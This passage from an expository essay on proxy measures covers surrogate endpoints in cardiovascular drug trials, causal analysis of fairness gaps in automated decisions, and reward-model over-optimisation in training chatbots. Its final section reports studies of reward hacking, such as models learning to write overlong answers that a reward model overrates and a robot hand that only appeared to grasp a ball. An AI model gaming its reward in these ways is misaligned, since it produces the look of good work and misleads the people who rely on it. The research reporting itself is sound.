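| Treatment | Good readings | Deaths among them | Bad readings | Deaths among them | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 400 | 20 (5%) | 600 | 60 (10%) | 80 |
| Drug that meets the criterion | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 20 (10%) | 60 |
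| Drug with a side effect | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 30 (15%) | 110 |

The drug that meets the criterion lowers the risk of death from 10% to 5% for 400 patients, which prevents 20 deaths. The other drug has the same benefit, but it also adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk, which causes 50 deaths. Although it improves the marker, and patients with good readings do better than patients with bad ones on either treatment, 30 more patients die on this drug than on the placebo. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

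The paradox can arise even when the drug has no side effects and a better reading helps every patient. Suppose a drug raises a marker by 10 points in 80 patients and lowers it by 10 points in 20 others, so the average rises by 6. Among the 80, each added point reduces the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, so the drug prevents 0.8 deaths. Among the 20, who are much sicker, each point matters ten times as much, so the drug causes 2 deaths. The average reading, like any index, doesn't show who gained and who lost.

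Researchers usually apply Prentice's criterion by turning it into conditions they can check in a trial. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* lists four. The treatment must improve the clinical endpoint, it must improve the surrogate, and the surrogate must be correlated with the clinical endpoint. Fourth, the treatment's effect on the clinical endpoint must no longer be statistically significant after researchers adjust for the surrogate. A trial can meet this last condition just because it is too small to detect the remaining effect.

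*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard, since few drugs do only one thing. A surrogate that meets it can still mislead. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the surrogate and the outcome may share other causes, and that adjusting for a reading is not the same as holding it fixed in an experiment. In the table, half of the patients with good readings on each drug have them only because of the drug. These patients may be frailer than the placebo patients who have good readings without it, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the drug's effect.

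### Why different mechanisms should agree

LDL cholesterol has a much better record than HDL. Silverman and colleagues (2016) combined 49 trials with about 312,000 participants. Statins reduced major vascular events by 23% for each 1 mmol/L (about 39 mg/dL) they lowered LDL. Other established treatments reduced them by 25% for the same drop in LDL. These included a special diet, ezetimibe (which blocks the absorption of cholesterol), drugs that bind bile acids in the gut, and an operation that bypasses part of the small intestine.

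Later trials mostly fit the pattern. Sabatine and colleagues (2018) found that non-statin drugs reduced risk by about 21% per mmol/L in patients whose LDL was already low. Lincoff and colleagues (2024) found a 25% reduction for bempedoic acid, which blocks cholesterol production at an earlier step than statins do. In *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026), Ray, a professor of public health who has led several lipid trials, said that lowering LDL by five different pathways has helped patients, with about 22% less risk for every 38 mg/dL (about 1 mmol/L).

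A little algebra shows why the agreement matters. Suppose treatment j lowers the marker by αⱼ and the risk by βⱼ, where

βⱼ = b × αⱼ + dⱼ.

The first term is the benefit that comes through the marker, and dⱼ is everything else the treatment does. If a statin lowers LDL by 1 unit and risk by 22%, we can't tell whether LDL did all the work (b = 22, d = 0) or none of it (b = 0, d = 22). More statin trials don't help much, because every statin may have the same extra effects. But dividing by αⱼ gives

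βⱼ / αⱼ = b + dⱼ / αⱼ.

If a diet, an operation and several unrelated drugs all give nearly the same ratio, dⱼ/αⱼ must be nearly the same for all of them. Either their other effects are small, or each has extra benefits that happen to be proportional to its effect on LDL. The second explanation becomes harder to believe with every new mechanism, so the agreement is good evidence that LDL is on the causal path to heart attacks. In the two-cause model, LDL and heart attacks are linked whichever of these treatments doctors use.

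However, the mechanisms of the treatments in Silverman's main comparison are less independent than they look, because they all lead the liver to make more LDL receptors, which remove LDL particles from the blood. The agreement between their results therefore can't fully separate the benefit of lower LDL from the benefit of more receptors. A drug that lowered LDL in another way would be a stricter test.

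Blood pressure passes a similar test. Law and colleagues (2009) analysed 147 trials and found that lowering systolic pressure by 10 mmHg reduced coronary events by about 22% and strokes by about 41%. The five main classes of drug lower pressure in different ways: some make the body excrete salt, some relax blood vessels and others slow the heart. Yet for the same fall in pressure, they prevented heart disease and stroke about equally well, except that calcium channel blockers were slightly better against stroke and beta-blockers gave extra protection soon after a heart attack.

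The agreement is weaker for heart failure. ALLHAT, a large American trial, compared the blood-pressure drug doxazosin with a diuretic, which makes the body excrete salt and water. Patients on doxazosin had only slightly higher blood pressure, and about as many died of coronary disease or had heart attacks as in the diuretic group. But about twice as many developed heart failure, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial in 2000. A good surrogate for one illness can therefore be a poor one for another.

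### Comparing effects across trials

Checking for agreement across mechanisms is a special case of trial-level meta-analysis. Researchers collect many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the clinical endpoint. For each trial, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the endpoint. They then plot one effect against the other, with a point for each trial, and fit a line. If the points lie close to the line, researchers can use it to predict a new drug's effect on the endpoint from its effect on the surrogate.

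Weir and Taylor describe two measures of how well a surrogate works. *Individual-level* R² is the share of the variation in patients' outcomes explained by their surrogate readings. *Trial-level* R² is the share of the variation in treatment effects on the outcome explained by treatment effects on the surrogate. Regulators need the trial-level measure. HDL, for example, predicts which patients will have heart attacks, but a rise in HDL during a trial is a poor guide to whether the drug will prevent them.

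Researchers calculate the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on a surrogate from which they can confidently predict some clinical benefit, because a high R² doesn't show how large that effect must be. Suppose past trials imply that risk falls by 20% for each unit a drug lowers the marker, and that the prediction for a new trial could be wrong by 10 percentage points either way. A drug that lowers the marker by 0.3 units would be predicted to reduce risk by 6%, but the true effect could be anything from a 4% increase to a 16% reduction. The drug would have to lower the marker by more than half a unit for the whole range to be a reduction.

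This range comes from the drugs in past trials, and a new class may have side effects that none of them had. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 20 mg/dL, which by Ray's rule should have meant about 12% fewer events, but patients had 25% more. No analysis of statin trials could have predicted this, because statins don't raise blood pressure and aldosterone as torcetrapib does.

Even drugs with the same target can have different results. European Biotechnology's *CHMP backs first CETP inhibitor after two decades of failure* describes what happened to the CETP inhibitors that followed torcetrapib, and the table adds the main findings of their outcome trials.

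| Drug | Change in HDL | Change in LDL | Major cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib (stopped 2006) | +72% | −25% | 25% more |
| Dalcetrapib (stopped 2012) | +31% to +40% | almost none | no clear change |
| Evacetrapib (stopped 2015) | +133% | −31% | no clear change |
| Anacetrapib (trial ended 2017) | +104% | −18% (all non-HDL cholesterol) | 9% fewer |

Evacetrapib raised HDL the most but didn't help patients. Anacetrapib helped a little, but the fall in non-HDL cholesterol, about 17 mg/dL, is enough to explain that. A fall of that size implies a benefit of about 10% by Ray's rule, which leaves no benefit to attribute to the doubling of HDL. Anacetrapib also didn't increase deaths in a trial of more than 30,000 people, so torcetrapib's harm probably came from something specific to torcetrapib rather than from blocking CETP.

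The evacetrapib result is also a problem for LDL as a stand-in, since the same rule predicts about 15% fewer events. Patients took the drug for only about two years, which may have been too short for a benefit to appear. CETP inhibitors also seem to remove cholesterol from LDL particles more than they reduce the number of particles, and the number may be what does the damage. If so, LDL cholesterol is itself a proxy for the number of particles, and it works well for statins because they lower both.

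### When genetics and a trial disagree

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is an LDL-like particle whose level is mostly inherited. People with gene variants that raise it have more heart disease, so genetic evidence suggested that it was a cause, which was not the case for HDL. In November 2026 researchers presented the first outcome trial of pelacarsen, a drug that targets Lp(a). The drug lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78% in more than 8,300 patients with cardiovascular disease, but made no difference to how soon they had a heart attack, a stroke or another major event, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026).

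Ray told Campbell that he still considers Lp(a) a cause. Pelacarsen might have to be given earlier, for longer or to people with even higher levels, or it might help only patients whose other risks are uncontrolled. These explanations are reasonable, because a gene variant acts over a whole lifetime and the patients in the trial were already ill. But researchers had not expected these limits from the genetic evidence, and only further trials can show whether any of the explanations is right. Genetic studies are better at ruling out a surrogate than at showing that a drug will work.

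### How regulators use surrogates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts lower LDL cholesterol or blood pressure as sufficient grounds for ordinary approval. For some serious diseases, it can also grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, usually on condition that the company runs a further trial. The agency doesn't always have strong evidence for the surrogates it chooses. In 2024, Wallach and colleagues examined 37 surrogates that it lists for chronic diseases other than cancer, and found no suitable meta-analysis linking the surrogate to a clinical outcome for 22.

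Agencies that decide whether a health service should pay for a drug often ask for more. Britain's NICE wants companies to quantify the relationship between the surrogate and the final outcome and explore its uncertainty. Weir and Taylor quote its guidance that an association between the two across individual patients, especially within a single trial, is not enough. Some agencies set a minimum R², although Weir and Taylor think the right level also depends on context. They favour conditional approval, with a second decision once a trial has measured what matters to patients. In 2024 they and other researchers published *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for reporting trials that rely on surrogates.

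Two recent drug approvals were based on LDL cholesterol. In one, the FDA approved enlicitide in July 2026 because it lowered LDL by 56% and 59% in two trials, before anyone knew its effect on heart attacks. Enlicitide blocks PCSK9, a protein that destroys LDL receptors. Injected antibodies against the same protein had already prevented heart attacks and strokes, so regulators were relying on the record of blocking PCSK9 as well as on the LDL results.

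That record improved in November. Inclisiran, which stops the liver from making PCSK9, had been sold for years based on its effect on LDL. It has now reduced major cardiovascular events in people who already had cardiovascular disease, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Ray had predicted that nobody would doubt the role of LDL if the inclisiran trials succeeded. The result is another success for the PCSK9 pathway, but it does not test a new one.

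Obicetrapib is a riskier case, because it is a CETP inhibitor like torcetrapib. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Ubeslo* (2026), issued when the agency's advisory committee backed the drug in July 2026, names only one benefit, lower LDL cholesterol, and lists high blood pressure among the most common side effects. The European Commission approved the drug in September but requires the company to submit the final results of PREVAIL, the outcome trial that began in 2022, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026).

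The early evidence is favourable but weak. NewAmsterdam Pharma's poster *Mediation Analysis on LDL C and LPa from Pooled Broadway and Brooklyn* (2026) reports that patients on obicetrapib had fewer cardiovascular events over a year in two shorter trials, but only 123 patients had any event. PREVAIL has no results yet. The company planned an interim analysis for the last quarter of 2026 and expects to announce the result in early 2027. If the trial doesn't stop then, the company expects to finish it by the end of 2027, according to Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026*. European doctors may therefore prescribe obicetrapib for more than a year before anyone knows whether it prevents heart attacks.

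## Closing the gap between groups in automated decisions

Companies, courts and hospitals use software to help decide whom to hire, release or treat, and they often check it for discrimination with a single number. The *parity gap* is the difference between two groups' rates of a favourable decision. If a company offers jobs to 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, the gap is 10 points. The gap is an index because several causes can widen or narrow it. A designer who targets the gap can close it without removing any of those causes.

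### Three sources of a gap

In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) divide the gap into three parts. The *direct effect* is different treatment of people who differ only in group membership. The *indirect effect* works through characteristics that group membership influences, such as education. The *spurious effect* comes from background characteristics that are correlated with group membership but not caused by it, as when the women who apply for a job happen to be younger than the men.

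To separate the parts, start with the women's actual rate of job offers, r₀, and change one thing at a time. Let r₁ be the rate these women would have if the company treated them as men and nothing else changed. Let r₂ be their rate if their later characteristics had also developed as they would have for men. Finally, let r₃ be the men's actual rate. Then

gap = r₃ − r₀ = (r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + (r₃ − r₂).

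The three brackets are the direct, indirect and spurious effects. Plečko and Bareinboim write the same sum as TV = DE − IE − SE, with minus signs because they measure the last two changes in the opposite direction. The sum always holds, but r₁ and r₂ are hard to estimate because nobody observes them.

Suppose a company gives applicants a test, and the men and women who apply have the same background.

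| | Pass the test | Offers to those who pass | Offers to those who fail | Offers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Women | 70% | 52% | 12% | 40% |

The gap is zero, but a woman is 8 points less likely to get an offer than a man with the same result. If the company treated women as it treats men, 48% of them would get offers. The direct effect is 8 points in men's favour, and an indirect effect of 8 points in women's favour cancels it out. If the company ended the penalty, a gap of 8 points in women's favour would open, and anyone judging by the gap would think the company had become less fair.

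A large gap can be just as ambiguous. Plečko and Bareinboim use a stylised version of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in which the men's admission rate is 14 percentage points higher. In one model, the university ignores sex. Science departments admit applicants at a rate 70 points higher than arts departments, and 70% of men but only 50% of women apply to them, which produces the 14-point gap. In another model, the choice of department makes no difference, and the university adds 14 points to every man's chances. The gap is the same in both models, but only the second university discriminates directly.

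The direct effect is an average, so it can also hide opposite effects that cancel out. In another of their examples, a company is 20 points less likely to hire a young woman than a young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman. With equal numbers of young and older applicants, the average direct effect is zero.

Plečko and Bareinboim also applied the method to American census data from 2018, in which male government employees earned about $14,000 a year more than female ones. They estimated a direct effect of about $10,000 and an indirect effect of about $5,100 through family status, education and type of work. But the direct estimate includes the effect of anything the data left out. If men had more years of experience and the census did not record it, their higher pay for that experience would look like direct discrimination.

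### A predictor with no gap

Suppose a company trains a program on its past salaries to suggest pay for new staff. Half the past staff were men, and men scored 2 points higher than women on average on a skills test. Each point added £1,000 to pay and being a man added another £1,000, so the average pay gap was £3,000.

The company now asks for the most accurate program that has no gap. If the program pays q thousand pounds per test point and adds p thousand to every man's salary, its gap is p + 2q, so p must be −2q. The company does best with q = 1, because the program then makes the right distinctions among men and among women. This makes p equal to −2, so the program takes £2,000 off every man's salary to cancel what men gain from the test. The direct effect has changed from £1,000 in men's favour to £2,000 against them. The program would be the same if the company had never favoured men.

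Plečko and Bareinboim's Fair Prediction Theorem extends this to models with any number of background factors and later characteristics. In these models, each variable except group membership is a weighted sum of the variables that influence it, plus noise. If all the weights are drawn at random between −1 and 1, there is zero probability that the most accurate linear predictor with no gap will have direct, indirect and spurious effects that are all zero.

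The proof is mostly geometry. Let a be the list of true weights on the variables that determine the outcome, and b the list that the predictor uses. The predictor's mean squared error is

1 + (a − b)ᵀ Σ (a − b),

where Σ holds the average product of each pair of variables. This error is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at b = a. The predictor's gap is cᵀb, where c lists the differences between the two groups' averages, so the predictors with no gap form a flat surface through the origin. The best of them is the lowest point of the bowl on that surface:

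b = a − Σ⁻¹c × (cᵀa) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

The list c is a sum, c₁ + c₂ + c₃, with one part for each effect. Closing the gap makes the total cᵀb zero, but the direct effect vanishes only if c₁ᵀb is also zero. Multiplying out the fraction turns this second condition into a polynomial equation in the randomly drawn weights. The weights that satisfy it form a surface with no volume, much as a line on a page has no area, so a random draw satisfies it with probability zero.

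This result may not apply to a real company, whose weights aren't random draws and may include exact zeros. If men and women had the same background and did equally well on the test, only the direct effect would be left, and closing the gap would remove it. An effect also counts as nonzero however small it is. Plečko and Bareinboim partly address this by proving that, for any number of variables, there is some tolerance such that all three effects fall within it in at most a quarter of the random models. But they can't calculate the tolerance in general, and it might be tiny. The theorem also assumes a linear predictor, while many real systems are not linear and make yes-or-no decisions. It shows that closing the gap isn't guaranteed to remove the harm, but measuring how much is left in a particular case requires data.

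### Three methods tested on COMPAS

American courts have used a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that it gave Black defendants higher risk scores than comparable white defendants. Plečko and Bareinboim used the data, which come from Broward County, Florida, to train new predictors of reoffending within two years. They treated age and sex as background characteristics, and juvenile offences, other earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge as later ones.

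They compared an ordinary predictor with three that are meant to close the gap between white and non-white defendants:

- *Reweighing* gives some past cases more influence than others, so that race and reoffending are no longer related in the training data.
- The *reductions* method looks for the most accurate predictor whose gap stays within a limit.
- *Reject-option classification* starts with an ordinary predictor and changes its decisions afterwards, with a different cut-off for each group.

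All three methods made the gap much smaller, but none brought the direct, indirect and spurious effects all to zero. The theorem would lead us to expect this, although it covers linear predictors and these were not linear. Closing a gap can also add a new cause of unequal predictions. The third method uses separate cut-offs by race, so two defendants with the same record and score can get different predictions because of their race.

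The results come from one dataset, and the estimated effects depend on the causal model that Plečko and Bareinboim assumed. But that assumption doesn't favour any of the three methods, and one intervenes before training, one during it and one after it.

### Constraining each effect separately

Plečko and Bareinboim propose replacing the single constraint on the gap with separate constraints on the direct, indirect and spurious effects. They prove that if their causal model is right, the resulting predictor has none of these effects. A company can drop the constraint on any effect it considers legitimate.

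The table shows the mean squared error of each choice in the salary example, in thousands of pounds, calculated assuming that test scores within each sex and the other influences on pay each have a variance of 1.

| Rule for the program | Pay per test point | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | £1,000 | £1,000 | £2,000 | £3,000 | 1.00 |
| No gap | £1,000 | −£2,000 | £2,000 | £0 | 3.25 |
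| No direct or indirect effect | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 | 4.25 |
| No direct effect | £1,250 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,500 | 1.13 |
| No direct effect, test counts as before | £1,000 | £0 | £2,000 | £2,000 | 1.25 |

Removing both effects forces the program to ignore the test, which makes it the least accurate of the five. If the company thinks the test is a fair basis for pay, it might remove only the direct effect. But the program then pays £1,250 per point. This preserves part of the old discrimination through the test, because a high score is also a sign that the employee is a man, and men used to be paid more.

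*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) proposes a rule that prevents this. The effect along a permitted path should be the same in the predictions as in the real outcomes. In the example, the test would still raise men's average pay by exactly £2,000, as in the last row.

Someone still has to decide which paths to permit. American discrimination law makes a similar distinction. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of their group and corresponds roughly to the direct effect. *Disparate impact* means using a rule that looks neutral but harms one group and covers the other two effects. An employer can defend such a rule as a *business necessity* if it is relevant to the job.

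Nobody can make this decision from the statistics alone. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a firm that hires accountants by their scores on a test. Women do better than men of the same age, and older candidates do better than younger ones, but the women who apply are younger because many leave the profession early. The two effects are 14 points each and cancel out. If the women leave because they prefer other work, this may be acceptable. If employers drive them out, it probably isn't, but the data on applicants would look the same in both cases.

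Three categories may also be too few. In the COMPAS data, Plečko and Bareinboim estimated an indirect effect of 5.3 points and a spurious effect of 4.3 points. They then imagine a judge who lets the courts use age, earlier adult offences and the seriousness of the charge, but not sex or juvenile offences. Both effects then mix permitted and forbidden paths, so the analyst has to divide each one further.

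The choice of paths is also relevant to an old dispute about how to measure fairness. Some people want a zero gap, while others want *predictive parity*, which means that people who get the same prediction have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group. No predictor can satisfy both unless the outcome is unrelated to group membership. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that the two are ends of a scale. Permitting no path leads to a zero gap, permitting every path leads to predictive parity, and most real cases fall somewhere between. This clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle who is right.

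The method also requires causal knowledge that a company may not have. An analyst has to know which characteristics group membership influences and which it doesn't. She doesn't have to know how the characteristics within each set affect one another, because Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the main estimates don't depend on it. But she must assume that no hidden factor affects, for example, both test scores and pay. If children of rich parents do better on the test and also get higher salaries through family contacts, she will overestimate how much the test itself matters. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues warn in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) that such assumptions often can't be tested with the available data.

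### Levelling down

Closing a gap can also hurt one group without helping the other, which was Parfit's worry about levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its designers want to equalise *recall*, the share of future cancers that the system catches. Suppose 1,000 patients in each group will develop cancer.

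| Version of the system | Cancers missed, white patients | Cancers missed, Black patients | Total missed | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 300 | 400 | 20 points |
| Flags more borderline Black patients | 100 | 200 | 300 | 10 points |
| Also flags fewer borderline white patients | 200 | 200 | 400 | 0 points |
| Flags still more Black patients instead | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 points |

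The first change catches 100 more cancers but also causes some false alarms. The second closes the gap by missing 100 more cancers among white patients, which helps no Black patients and brings the total number of missed cancers back to what it was at the start.

Designers seldom set out to lower one group's recall. They usually ask for the most accurate system that treats the groups equally, and a false alarm reduces accuracy as much as a missed cancer does. Changing borderline decisions loses the least accuracy, because the system was close to guessing on them, and each further change loses more than the last. Moving both groups towards the middle therefore loses less accuracy than moving one group all the way. If the loss rises with the square of the change, raising one group's recall by 20 points loses 400 units, while raising one group's by 10 and lowering the other's by 10 loses only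 200. A government that targets an index in the two-cause model divides its budget for the same reason.

Mittelstadt and colleagues looked for this pattern in two popular sets of fairness tools, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, using examples from the tools' own guides. In Fairlearn, they enforced three kinds of equality on census data. Each time, the tool raised the relevant rate for the worse-off group and lowered it for the other. A method from AI Fairness 360 did the same to women and men. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods for image recognition narrowed the gap in recall by lowering average recall for every group.

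A lower rate for the better-off group isn't always levelling down. If a company has 100 jobs to fill and hires more women, it must hire fewer men, but the jobs go to women instead. Cancer detection is different, because catching one patient's cancer doesn't have to stop the system from catching another's. Reports usually give the size of the gap but not each group's rate, which makes it hard to tell these cases apart. Publishing both rates would solve that problem with almost no extra work.

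Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum standard for every group in place of equality between groups. A hospital might require the system to catch at least 90% of cancers among Black patients and among white patients. The designers then gain nothing by making the system worse for anyone. In a test on the census data, this rule raised women's rate of favourable decisions to match men's without lowering men's. In another version, the researchers raised women's rate only as far as the ordinary method had. Neither men's rate nor the accuracy of decisions about men fell, so the men's losses under the ordinary method had not helped women.

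For a given gap between groups, levelling up usually produces a less accurate system, and more false alarms mean someone has to pay for more scans. A lender or employer with a fixed budget may be unable to raise one group's rate without lowering the other's.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be useful as pressure. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing all marriage licences until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. Similarly, a developer could hold back a system that works well only for the largest group of customers, which would give the company a reason to improve it for everyone else. This is a temporary tactic that someone has to choose and defend, whereas the fairness tools level down automatically.

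### What the simple gap is good for

An auditor can calculate the parity gap from a list of decisions and each person's group, without seeing inside the software or settling what caused the gap. A company that chooses the causal model can attribute a difference to a legitimate cause or leave out a characteristic that would count against it, but it can't change the parity gap without changing its decisions.

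A gap is also evidence that at least one of the three effects isn't zero, because the gap is their sum, though in a small sample it can arise by chance. The absence of a gap doesn't show that all three effects are zero, as the company with the 8-point penalty shows. Mittelstadt and colleagues think that measures like this give a helpful warning when people use them for diagnosis. They object to using them to choose which system to deploy, which they describe as another example of Goodhart's law.

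An auditor who finds a large gap can look for the reason, starting by comparing people from different groups who have similar records. If the decisions have serious consequences, a small gap is worth checking in the same way, because two large effects may be cancelling each other out.

In the United States, the government has become less likely to act on such a warning. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order did not change the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still go to court with evidence that an employer's software selects one group much less often than another.

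## Training AI systems on proxy rewards

An employer can check hiring software for a parity gap without training the software to close it. But chatbot developers usually train on their proxy, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict the choice. The reward model gives any answer a single score, and the developers use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot write high-scoring answers.

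The reward model's score combines accuracy, tone, safety and anything else that influenced the raters into a single number. A chatbot can raise it by improving any of these, or by writing the kind of answer that the reward model overrates.

### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimised to raise such a score. Paying people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller reward models on most of the labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

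They did this with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n*, which leaves the language model unchanged. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd).

Here R is the gain over the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, choosing the best of about 150 answers would give the largest gain, 1.0. Choosing from 60,000 would give 0.66, and choosing from 24 million would be no better than picking at random. For reinforcement learning the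 formula was R = d(α − β log d).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after trying up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model was barely better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise sooner, although the researchers tried only two sizes.

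Normally distributed noise in the small model's scores can't explain the fall in the gold score, because it would only slow the rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any the raters compared.

The gold model is the main weakness of the experiment. It was the same kind of network as the small models, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. It also didn't reproduce the mistakes people make. In an earlier experiment, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. Over-optimisation with real raters could therefore be worse than the curve shows.

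### What researchers have found since

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports much the same curve for these methods, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much more data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

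√min(log C, K),

where C is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K exceeds roughly log C, further optimisation brings no more gain and risks doing harm. Because of the logarithm, collecting data is a slow remedy. If data is what limits the gain, doubling what 1,000 comparisons allow would take a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in C explained 57%. But log C without the square root explained 99.0%, so that test mainly confirms that returns diminish sharply. Including the square root gave significantly better predictions for the two larger reward models. The researchers chose among answers that a fixed model had already written,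 and have not yet tested the formula on a chatbot in training or with human raters.

### Why rare large errors matter

Let the proxy be M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of pushing M very high depends on how common very large errors are. A top score can come from an excellent answer or a huge error, so if huge errors are more common, most top scores will come from errors.

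In the made-up example below, the true values of answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the first case, the errors are also normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the second, one answer in a thousand instead gets an error with a standard deviation of 10. In the third, those rare answers also have an average true value of −3. The table gives the average true value of answers at each score.

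| Score | Small errors only | Rare large errors | Rare large errors on bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 0.1 | −2.9 |

The correlation between score and true value is 0.89 in the first case and 0.86 in the other two, so a developer who checked a few hundred random answers probably wouldn't notice a difference. Raising the score from 2 to 4 helps in all three cases, but raising it from 4 to 6 helps only in the first, because in the other two a large error produced more than 99% of the scores of 6.

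El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing the proxy M further is useless and *strong* when it does harm to the goal G. Formally, the correlation between M and G among the answers with the highest M approaches zero in the weak form and is negative in the strong form. When the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the weak form results, and the goal rises and then stays level. Errors that follow a power law, under which enormous errors remain fairly common, can produce the strong form. If the chance of an enormous error depends on G, the average of G can fall without limit even though the error averages zero.

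They also suggest a rough rule for errors of the dangerous kind. If the correlation between M and G is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about half of the candidates. At 0.99 it is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. Suppose the goal and the error are both normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among answers that score above some high value m, the average goal is then about

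m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, each extra point of m is worth 0.8 points of the goal if c is 0. It is worth 0.71 if c is 0.25, so that the errors tend to raise the scores of good answers, and 1.0 if c is −0.25. In all three cases the goal keeps improving as the proxy rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the *benign* form. The correlation between M and G among the top scorers still shrinks to zero, but only because their scores lie so close together that errors account for most of the remaining differences.

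They define the other forms by what happens to the average goal, which stays below its maximum in the weak form and falls to its minimum in the strong form. They construct a strong case in which large errors are most likely for the worst answers. In that case, the goal falls faster when enormous errors are rarer, the reverse of the usual pattern. One constructed case doesn't show how often this happens, but it means a developer can't judge the danger from the size of the errors alone.

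Even a moderate scoring error can slow training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers a bad answer that gets a mediocre score, above the chatbot's current average but below the best answer's score. Training may move the chatbot towards the bad answer and stall there.

### Correlated proxies and a penalty for unusual behaviour

People choose a proxy because it seems to track the goal in the behaviour they are used to seeing. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of reward hacking on this. A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and the *base policy* is one used for comparison, such as ordinary human driving or a chatbot before reward training. A reward is an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs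 if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

In one simulation, a few self-driving cars regulate the traffic around human drivers. The goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when the cars drive much as people do, but this correlation breaks down when training maximises speed, and commutes get longer than under the base policy.

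They therefore penalise a policy for departing from the base policy. Let L be how many times as often the new policy produces a given situation and action as the base policy does. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the average of (L − 1)² under the base policy. If we measure gains in standard deviations under the base policy, then

gain in goal ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

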